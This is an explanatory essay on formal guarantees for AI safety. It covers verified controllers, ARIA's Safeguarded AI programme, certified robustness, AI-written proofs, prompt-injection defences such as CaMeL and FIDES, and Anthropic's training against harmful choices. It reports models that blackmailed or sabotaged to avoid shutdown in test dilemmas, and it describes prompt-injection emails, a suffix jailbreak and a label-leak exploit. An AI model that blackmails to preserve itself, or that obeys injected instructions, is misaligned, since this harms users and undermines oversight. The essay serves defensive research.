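
The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows.

Suppose that a warehouse robot must never run into a wall. In the world model, the robot moves at up to 2 metres per second, and braking reduces its speed by 1 metre per second every second. At speed v it therefore needs v²/2 metres to stop, which is 2 metres at full speed. If d is its distance from the wall, the robot is safe as long as

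v²/2 ≤ d.

The control software checks this condition constantly and brakes when waiting any longer would violate it. Braking reduces both sides at the same rate, so the condition stays true until the robot stops. The verifier only has to show that the condition holds at the start and that no permitted action violates it. "Preservation" in a proof of type soundness works the same way.

The robot's route can come from a neural network that nobody understands, because the braking software overrides it. Engineers call this kind of override a shield. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) built shields to stop simulated cars from hitting other road users. Some of these shields also work when sensor readings arrive late. A late reading shows where a pedestrian was a moment ago, so the shield has to allow for every place the pedestrian could have reached since.

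For a power grid or a large robot, people usually can't find a condition as simple as v²/2 ≤ d. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann suggests training a neural network to find a condition instead. The network wouldn't need to be reliable, because a small trusted program would check whether its condition rules out the failure, and checking a condition is much easier than finding one.

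Existing methods work best on small, well-understood systems. According to *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026), methods that build control software from a specification need an explicit, finite model of the environment. Methods that add proofs while an AI system learns need either an accurate model of the dangers or exact knowledge of how the environment behaves, or they don't scale to large problems.

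### The physical world as a specification problem

If someone spills water on the warehouse floor, the robot may slow by only 0.5 metres per second each second. It then needs 4 metres instead of 2 to stop from full speed, and it hits the wall. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to a dry floor.

Andrew Dickson objected to the whole approach in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety. He argued that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. For most of the harms people fear from AI, nobody has an accurate enough model or could collect the data it would need. To prove that a DNA-printing machine will never make anything harmful, for instance, engineers would have to model how the human body responds to every possible strand of DNA.

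Supporters of guaranteed safety reply that a model can be useful without being exact. An engineer who isn't sure how the floor affects braking can assume only that braking slows the robot by at least 0.5 metres per second every second, and prove that the robot stops in time on any floor where that holds. ARIA's *Funded projects*, a list of research teams in the same British programme, describes the aim as a model that "soundly over-approximates" the real system, meaning that it allows everything the system can do, along with some things it can't.

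As with a sound type checker, the drawback is false alarms. On a dry floor, the robot now brakes twice as early as it needs to. When there is only a little uncertainty, false alarms just make the robot a bit slow. But a model of human society that covered everything that might happen would probably include a disaster after almost any action, so the verifier would approve nothing useful.

Ammann's plan addresses this in two other ways. A specification can limit the probability of harm relative to what it would have been if the system had done nothing, so the system doesn't have to prevent every accident. A monitor can also compare the model with sensor readings and hand control to a simpler backup system when they don't match. In the warehouse, the monitor might detect that the robot is slowing less than it should. This helps only if the monitor detects the mismatch while the backup can still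 prevent the harm.

Delgrange proposes keeping track of where the model has been tested. In his example, a delivery robot does most of its learning in the main corridor of a warehouse, then finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there. A verifier that accounted for how little data supports the prediction would not certify the route. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda, and much of it has yet to be built.

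Dickson's objection seems strongest for harms that depend on how people react, such as manipulation or the misuse of scientific advice, and weakest for machines with well-understood physics. Most of the possible applications Ammann lists are engineered systems, such as medical devices, power grids and aircraft. For scientific models of epidemics or the climate, she suggests that researchers may have to verify that a model is consistent rather than correct.

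Even with a perfect model, people would still have to settle who decides which risks are acceptable. Whoever writes a specification for a power grid, for example, might have to weigh a small chance of a blackout against higher bills for everyone. Ammann's programme therefore also invited social scientists to study how the people affected could take part in such decisions.

### A programme that changed its target

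The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme since mid-2024. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. According to Ammann, who succeeded him, the original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that releases an AI's output only if a proof shows that the output is safe.

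ARIA first dropped a plan to pay a team to develop specialized AI for this work and moved the £18 million to its mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. He thought the programme would more likely than not have rejected every applicant.

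The programme then cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's main page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the original plan had allowed for the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, but that this was no longer possible. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to powerful AI.

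A gatekeeper protects only against AI systems whose owners use it, and the programme came to doubt that enough owners would. Verified software can protect a water company even if the attacker's AI has no safeguards. But the guarantee then covers the software under attack and does not limit what the AI system may do.

The programme ends in late 2027. Some of its theory projects have closed, while others continue, including one at the University of Birmingham on proofs about systems that behave partly at random. Researchers on an earlier project about pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their work. *ARIA*, a funding notice from Innovate UK Business Connect, lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team for the new cybersecurity projects. AI will help verify each team's product, and a separate team will attack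 it with AI tools.

There is some evidence that verified software can withstand attacks. Ammann notes that in an earlier American military programme, expert attackers failed to defeat verified components such as the seL4 kernel on real systems, including a manned helicopter. These components are ordinary software, which people write as instructions with precise meanings. A neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers set by training, and proving something about it requires other methods.

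### Bounding what a neural network can do

One method calculates every output a network could produce for a range of inputs. Consider a tiny network that looks at an image of two pixels, with brightness a and b between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It calculates

h₁ = max(0, a + b)
h₂ = max(0, a − b)
score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

and labels the image "light" if the score is above zero. The function max(0, …), which replaces negative numbers with zero, is a standard building block of real networks. If both pixels have brightness 0.5, the score is 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the label is "light".

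Suppose each pixel may change by up to 0.1. The verifier works through the network one step at a time and records the lowest and highest value each quantity could take. The table also shows the results for changes of up to 0.2.

| Quantity | Changes up to 0.1 | Changes up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| a + b | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| a − b | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
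| h₁ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| h₂ | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| score | 0.1 to 0.7 | −0.3 to 0.9 |

For changes of up to 0.1, the score is always positive, so the verifier has proved that the label can't change. This proof covers infinitely many images and takes only a few additions. For changes of up to 0.2, the verifier can't rule out a negative score.

That is a false alarm. The −0.3 combines the lowest h₁, which requires both pixels to be dark, with the highest h₂, which requires the first pixel to be bright, and no image can meet both conditions. A more precise verifier treats two cases separately. If a is at least b, the score simplifies to 2b − 0.5, and if a is less than b, it is a + b − 0.5. Neither can fall below 0.1, so the label is safe.

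The difficulty is the number of cases, which can double with every max(0, …) whose input might be positive or negative, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion cases. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem for networks of this kind is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every such problem quickly. They still verified some properties of experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 of these units. Later tools treat many cases together and can handle some networks with millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but large language models have many thousands of times more.

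Developers can also train a network so that simple bounds work well on it, but this makes it less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, ordinary networks label more than 99% of test images correctly. One of the better results for networks trained this way, published by Alessandro De Palma and colleagues in 2024, was 53%. The network's certified accuracy was 35%, meaning that for 35% of the images, the label was correct and the verifier proved that it would stay the same if every colour value changed by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

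### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them all and returns the most common label. This avoids analysing the network's internals. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 exactly how far someone can alter the original image without changing that label.

Changing the image slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the old and new clouds still largely overlap. So if nearly all the old copies were labelled "dog", most of the new ones must be too, however strange the network is. Let p be the share labelled "dog" and σ the strength of the noise. If someone changes the image by a distance δ, the share is still at least

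Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. "Dog" keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which is true for every distance smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

For example, if 97.7% of the copies are labelled "dog" and σ is 0.25, then R is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, each of which runs from 0 to 1.

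In practice, p is an estimate from a finite number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong. The certificate is therefore a statistical bound, but unlike a bound from testing ordinary images, it holds against an attacker who chooses the change. Stronger noise can extend the certificate to larger changes but makes the image harder to recognize.

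The method only has to run the network, so it works for much larger networks. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues combined two networks with a total of nearly 900 million parameters, one to remove noise from an image and one to label the cleaned image. Neither needed special training. The table compares the two studies on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Study | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy for changes up to 0.5 |
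|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 67% | 49% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2023 | 83% | 71% |

A guarantee that greatly reduced accuracy in 2019 reduced it much less four years later. The overhead of run-time checks in sound gradual typing fell in a similar way.

### How little the certificates cover

A distance of 0.5 is very small. The photographs typically have 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. If someone changes all of them equally, each can change by only about a third of one of its 255 steps, which nobody could see. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of √3, or about 1.7, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

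Engineers who build self-driving cars worry more about rain, fog and stickers on road signs than about the threats that many methods for making AI robust address. For this reason, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report from a workshop of AI safety researchers, describes these methods as relying on "narrow and artificial threat models". It also notes that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because nobody can write them as a formula.

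The certificate also covers only stability. If the network labels a stop sign as a speed limit, a verifier can certify that it will give every nearby image the same wrong label. Certified accuracy excludes such mistakes, but it can be calculated only for test images whose correct labels are known, so it can't show whether the network has labeled a new photograph from the road correctly.

Guarantees are even harder to provide for language models. In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a filter with a strict guarantee against one kind of attack, in which someone adds meaningless text to the end of a harmful request to get it past a model's safeguards. The filter checks the request as written, then without its last token (a word or part of a word), then without its last two, and so on up to a set number of tokens. It blocks the request if it judges any version harmful. If the added text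 is no longer than that limit, one version is the original request, so the filter blocks the attack whenever it would have blocked the original request alone.

An attacker can still rephrase the request or spread it over several messages. Checking the extra versions also gives the filter more chances to block something harmless. In the earlier formula, the guarantee has a perfect catch rate for added text if the filter recognizes the original request, but its scope is a small part of what people mean by a safe chatbot.

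### The falling cost of proofs

AI has greatly reduced the human work needed to produce some strict guarantees. In 2026, dozens of Anthropic's AI agents, under one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. By comparison, the seL4 proof took about 20 person-years.

AI can also prove that software meets a specification. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, gave AI models 423 specifications written in Lean and asked them to write a program for each, with a proof that the program met the specification. The models could search Lean's library of mathematics and take up to 50 steps per task, including attempts at a solution. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks. Yao concluded that researchers needed harder tests drawn from modern software.

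The largest result so far concerns software that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with Theorem, a verification company, on 123 open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by feeding them huge numbers of random inputs, a technique known as fuzzing. A typical fuzz test looks like this, in simplified form:

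```c
int test(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  parse(data, size);
  return 0;
}
```

The testing tool fills `data` with random bytes, runs the function and reports any crash. Anthropic's model Claude turned such tests into theorems of roughly this form:

for every input smaller than 64 MB, `test` exits normally.

The theorem rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proof covers all possible inputs, whereas fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the work produced about 180 million lines of proof. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

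The project also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

Because the proofs are about compiled code, a compiler bug can't undermine them, as it could a proof about the original C. But they assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Most phones and servers use other processors, and the library would need a new proof when compiled for one of those. The proofs also cover only the 239 functions that the tests start from, and only as the tests use them.

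### The remaining cost of specifications

In each of these successes, the AI did not have to work out what to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state: if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. Mathematicians had agreed on that statement for centuries, so all the difficulty was in the proof. Yao's models received finished specifications. For the 123 libraries, the requirement was "it never crashes", which is sensible for almost any program, so Claude didn't need to know what each library was for.

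A library can meet that requirement and still be wrong. For example, a compression program that never crashes might return a different file from the one it compressed. For some software, a public standard defines the correct behavior. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published description. But most programs have no such standard.

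Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, which break the implicit rules of how a program should behave, such as a rule that only the owner of an account may close it. These bugs rarely cause the crashes that automated tools look for. Like the specification errors that type checkers missed in old JavaScript projects, they are outside a proof's scope until someone writes the rule down.

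*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda discussed by more than 100 AI scientists and officials, distinguishes verification from validation, which are easy to confuse when a system is called "proved safe". Verification checks whether developers built the system according to its specification, while validation checks whether the system does what its users or society need. Making proofs easier to produce helps mainly with verification, although a failed proof sometimes reveals that the specification was wrong.

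Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people will need to be more careful about those. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, she calls getting them right for a real system "genuinely hard". Her programme is funding tools to help people find unstated assumptions and see examples of behaviour that a specification unexpectedly allows.

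AI can also help write specifications. Delgrange describes a loop in which a language model turns a person's instructions into a formal specification and a model of the environment, and a verifier checks for contradictions between them. For example, if a blocked corridor makes a delivery robot's task impossible, the language model revises the specification and tries again. But a specification without contradictions can still omit something important, such as the people who now have to walk through another corridor.

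This limits how far people can rely on an AI system they don't trust. A proof from such a system is useful because a separate program can check it, though the checker may occasionally have a bug. Nothing similar can check whether a specification captures what people want. A careless or hostile AI could write a specification that is too weak and then correctly prove that its program meets it. Ammann therefore lists how much AI can help her programme as an open question, since the answer depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are.

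## Two kinds of defence against prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in data that an AI agent reads, and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. Some developers try to make this rare by training models to ignore such instructions or by screening the data. Others design agents so that a model cannot cause certain kinds of harm even if it obeys the instructions. Researchers have tested both approaches on the same tasks, which allows an unusually direct comparison between strict guarantees and ones that sometimes fail.

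### A hostile email

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to summarize her recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. An attacker wrote one of the emails, telling the assistant to ignore its instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. The assistant needs permission to read and send mail for the user's task, so it can also carry out the attacker's.

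The model receives the user's request and the emails as one stream of text. Nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow the instructions in one part of that stream while treating the rest only as data (Willison, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

Real attacks can be much harder to spot. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It looks like a routine message about a company restructuring, with a list of tasks. Further down is a statement that the reader's assistant has full authorization to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. In tests, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about hiring.

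### Training and detectors

Developers can train a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to stick to the user's request. OpenAI also attacks its own browser agent with automated tools. When these tools found a new class of prompt injections, the company trained a new version of the model to resist them. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses to cooperate.

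Training has made models much more resistant to prompt injection. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each, with no defence other than the models' training. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025, but only 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show GPT-5.5 is immune, because the attacks were not adapted to it.

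A model's resistance to prompt injection also depends on what it is doing. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attacks failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers who could try 200 times succeeded 78.6% of the time. Additional safeguards reduced the 78.6% to 57.1%.

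A detector is a separate program that screens text for hidden instructions. Microsoft added one to its email filter in 2026, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026). OpenAI argues that detectors usually miss sophisticated attacks like the restructuring email, because recognizing one is as hard as recognizing a lie, and the detector often lacks the context to do so. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites research in which attackers who adapted to their target got past twelve recent defences.

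Both defences let some attacks through, but they are easy to adopt. They work with almost any task, and users don't have to write rules or change how they use the agent.

### Separating the planner from the reader

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an assistant between two models. The planner can use tools such as email, but it sees only the user's request. The reader processes untrusted text, but it has no tools. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, builds on this idea by having the planner write a program. For the request about the project, the program might look like this:

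```python
emails = search_inbox("Project X")
summary = reader("Summarize the progress", emails)
send_email(to="manager@company.com", body=summary)
```

The planner writes all three lines before either model receives the emails. Ordinary software then runs the lines, giving the emails to the reader and storing the reader's answer as `summary`, which the planner never receives. The attacker's instruction therefore reaches only the reader, which can't send anything.

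This separation isn't enough if the program takes an important detail from untrusted text. Willison gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder:

```python
email = get_last_email()
address = reader("Find Bob's email address", email)
send_email(to=address, body="Remember our meeting tomorrow")
```

If an attacker wrote that email, hidden instructions could make the reader return the attacker's address. The program would run as planned, but the reminder would go to the attacker. The mistake could be serious if the program were sending a confidential document instead.

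CaMeL therefore labels every value with its origin. The software that runs the program records that `email` came from outside and that `address` came from `email`. If a policy requires a trusted recipient for `send_email`, CaMeL blocks the message or asks the user to approve it, because `address` came from an outside source. Like `any` in TypeScript, the label spreads to anything the program derives from the value, but it restricts what the program can do with those values, whereas `any` turns off type checks. Security researchers call this method information-flow control.

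Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts public bug reports, one of which contains an instruction to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. Even if the model follows the instruction and reads the file, FIDES blocks the comment, because the agent has read private data and comments are public. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the model decide each step as it goes, so FIDES has to track the labels of everything the model has read.

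For narrower jobs, developers can use simpler designs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) presents six, all based on the rule that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. A customer-service agent, for example, might only choose from a fixed list of actions and never see their results. An agent that collects invoices could give each file to an isolated model that can answer only yes or no. The worst a hostile file can do is pass as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by sending a real one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current models, so they recommend limiting what each agent can do.

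### What the designs guarantee

Separation guarantees that the agent takes only actions that its plan allows, whatever the untrusted text contains. Labels guarantee that protected actions don't use data that the policy forbids. Both assume that the user's request contains no hidden instructions, such as in text pasted from a website, and that the software running the plan works correctly. Someone also has to choose the right labels and policies.

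Neither guarantees that a permitted action has the right content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Hidden instructions in a calendar entry can't make it send a second email, but they can change the contents of the first. Similarly, the hostile email about the project could make the summary describe a disaster that never happened.

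A plan can also allow so much that the guarantee means little. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL with its policies off and asked it to read a file and follow its instructions. The planner wrote a program with a separate instruction for each tool. The agent still did only what this plan allowed, but the plan let whoever wrote the file choose any of the tools.

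Labels are hard to get right, too. CaMeL blocks a program that emails an outsider only if the user's bank balance is above a certain amount, because the email would reveal something about the balance. But Garby and colleagues found that a program could get around this. Here is a version of their example:

```python
rich = True
check = True
if balance > 10000: check = False
if check: rich = False
if rich: send_email(to="outsider@example.com", body="rich!")
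```

If the balance is above 10,000, the third line sets `check` to false and CaMeL labels `check` secret. The program then skips the change to `rich`, so `rich` stays true without a secret label and CaMeL allows the email. If the balance is lower, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out, so the outsider can work out whether the balance is above 10,000. Computer scientists have known about such leaks since the 1970s. A hostile email can't directly add these lines, because the planner never reads it, but a sound system would block them whoever wrote them.

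A guarantee that holds for each agent may not hold for a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that all used CaMeL, without policies. A coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent, summarized it, and asked a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. The database contained a hidden instruction, which the coordinator included in the summary it put in its request. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted, so the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by making agents pass data separately from instructions.

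It isn't obvious what a strict guarantee should forbid. The classical rule, noninterference, requires that nothing an outsider sees depends on the user's private data. Dongol notes that this would forbid an assistant from answering meeting requests with the user's free times. He instead compares the agent with an imaginary copy that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an attacker can't learn anything from it that the copy wouldn't also reveal.

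Dongol gave a computer-checked proof that one simple defence meets this standard, assuming, among other things, that each injection triggers only one action. As soon as the agent reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool that an injection could use. An assistant that has to answer emails after reading them can't work this way. Blocking every action would also meet the standard, just as a type checker that rejects every program is sound.

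### The cost in finished tasks

AgentDojo is a shared benchmark that measures security and usefulness. It contains 97 tasks, such as paying bills and booking hotels, and hides attacks in the data that agents read. Garby and colleagues used its 16 banking tasks to compare CaMeL with their own agent, Randori. They ran each task three times without an attack and three times with each of nine attacks. Some of the attacked CaMeL runs did not finish, so the table counts only the ones that finished.

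| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
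| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

Turning on CaMeL's policies nearly halved the number of tasks it completed. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks, but TypeGuard, another design, had a similar drop. According to Garby and colleagues, it completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them.

The policies stopped few additional attacks because separation had already stopped more than 99% of all attacks. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. But the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and an attacker who knew that an agent had no policies could target the details the agent takes from untrusted text, such as Bob's address. The policies are therefore probably more useful than they were on the benchmark.

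Policies interfere with many ordinary tasks because those tasks need outside data to influence a sensitive action. An assistant can't pay a bill without using the account number on it. CaMeL could ask the user to approve such a payment, but people become careless when they have to approve many actions, as the programmers in Anthropic's test did.

Separation itself makes tasks harder, since the planner has to write a program for data it hasn't seen. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points. Better models may therefore lose less performance under strict designs, but they also resist more attacks without them.

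FIDES is designed to limit the loss of usefulness by hiding untrusted text from the model only when reading it would restrict what the agent can do next. Costa and colleagues report that, with suitable policies, it stopped all the attacks in AgentDojo. Under those policies, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, a stronger model.

Benchmarks may make strict designs look more practical than they are. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that in most benchmarks the user's request fully specifies the task. In real work, an agent often has to read data, such as a configuration file, before it can decide what to do. An agent that ignores such data looks safe on these benchmarks and loses little usefulness. When Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on new tasks that depend on such data, none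 was trustworthy, useful and fast at once.

### Why a sound design recorded two failures

Garby and colleagues wrote Randori in LLMbda, a small programming language they designed for AI agents. They proved in Lean that its labels always follow the data, so the leak involving the bank balance is impossible. Yet two of the 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded.

Both occurred in the same task. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. LLMbda normally stops untrusted data from controlling a payment, but its `endorse` command marks a piece of untrusted data as trusted. Randori's planner had used this command because the user's task was impossible without it, so the agent paid the attacker.

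This doesn't contradict the proof, because the guarantee allows for endorsements. No rule about the origin of data can tell a genuine bill from a fake one in the same file. AgentDojo, however, counts any attack that achieves its goal. CaMeL's designers recorded the same failure in their own tests and considered it outside the threats that CaMeL addresses.

Some recorded failures are false positives. In one travel task, AgentDojo counts an attack as successful if certain text appears in the agent's answer, so an agent that merely quotes a hostile hotel review can count as compromised. This accounts for CaMeL's other recorded failure.

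Without `endorse`, Randori blocked the false payment, but the number of tasks it completed fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. Like `unsafe` in Rust, `endorse` is a marked exception that reviewers can search for. The planner must decide where to use it before seeing any outside data, so a hostile file can't prompt it to add an endorsement. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing data this way never weakens the protection of secrets, so an endorsement may lead the agent to pay the wrong person but can't make it reveal the user's balance.

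### Cheaper designs

Two designs from 2026 use the type checkers of existing programming languages. TypeGuard uses Haskell's, and TACIT uses Scala's, which rejects any program the agent writes that could send secret data over the network. Both let the model keep planning after it reads untrusted text, so the whole plan doesn't have to be fixed in advance. Garby and colleagues report that TACIT resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks across AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. The attack that succeeded was another quoted hotel review.

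*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each action just before the agent carries it out. It compares the action's effects with what the user authorized and looks for any path by which untrusted or secret data could have influenced the action. On eight benchmarks, PACE lowered the share of completed tasks by at most three percentage points compared with an undefended agent. But the tested version can allow an authorized action that the path check would have blocked, and the paper's proof covers a stricter, untested version. Attackers who adapted to the tested version failed in all 30 attempts to make it exceed the user's authorization, but 30 attempts are too few to rule out a success rate of up to about 10%.

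### What products use

Products mostly rely on leaky defences, with strict rules for a few dangerous actions. Google's Chrome browser has an agent that can shop and fill in forms. According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), Google trained the agent's model on known attacks and runs a detector on every page the model reads. A second model, partly inspired by CaMeL, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action, not the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) lists this checker among Chrome's main protections.

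The checker is still an AI model that can misjudge an action, so it doesn't provide CaMeL's guarantee. Chrome's strict rules are narrower. For example, the browser requires the user's approval before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks. It also stops the agent from opening web addresses the model made up, because these could contain private data.

ChatGPT combines defences in a similar way. If training fails and the model tries to send information from the conversation to a third party, a check called Safe Url is supposed to detect this and either block it or ask the user. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder reports that the company also called strict guarantees "challenging". Microsoft (2025) describes combining detectors with strict blocks on known ways of leaking data.

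These narrow blocks resemble Google's run-time checks for C++. They cover only some of the danger, but they rarely get in a user's way, so a company can turn them on for everyone.

Full information-flow control is only beginning to reach ordinary developers. In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its toolkit for building agents as an experimental option. Microsoft said most agents relied on a written warning to the model or a homemade list of permitted items. It gave no figures, however, and was promoting an alternative.

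The new option deliberately leaves a security gap. If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats the tool's data as trusted and public, much as NullAway trusts libraries without annotations. Microsoft asked developers whether FIDES should treat such data as untrusted instead. That would close the gap, but FIDES would then block more harmless actions until developers had labelled all their tools.

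## Safeguards and commitments at AI companies

Imperfect guarantees protect most people who use AI against prompt injection and other risks. Companies train their models to behave well, run filters that block dangerous requests, and promise to hold back models they can't make safe. Anthropic has published a lot about how all three work in practice, although any company that evaluates its own safeguards has an interest in the result.

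### Training that carries over to new situations

Developers train a model's behaviour by showing it examples of good conduct, and hope it will also behave well in situations the examples don't cover.

In 2025, Anthropic tested AI models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an agent that reads a company's mail learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They used three tests to measure how often the model took a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

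| Training examples | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| The AI behaves well in dilemmas like those in the tests | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same with reasons, and about three times as much text | about 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | about 1% |

In the advice conversations, a person is tempted to break a rule or avoid oversight, and the AI only gives advice. These conversations looked much less like the tests, but they matched the best result with only 1/28 as much text. The result depended on the quality of the advice, which Claude had rewritten to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate rose to 19%.

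Training models on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefit of the documents lasted through later training.

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce bad behaviour in a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Similarly, silencing a type checker's warning with `any` can hide an error without fixing it.

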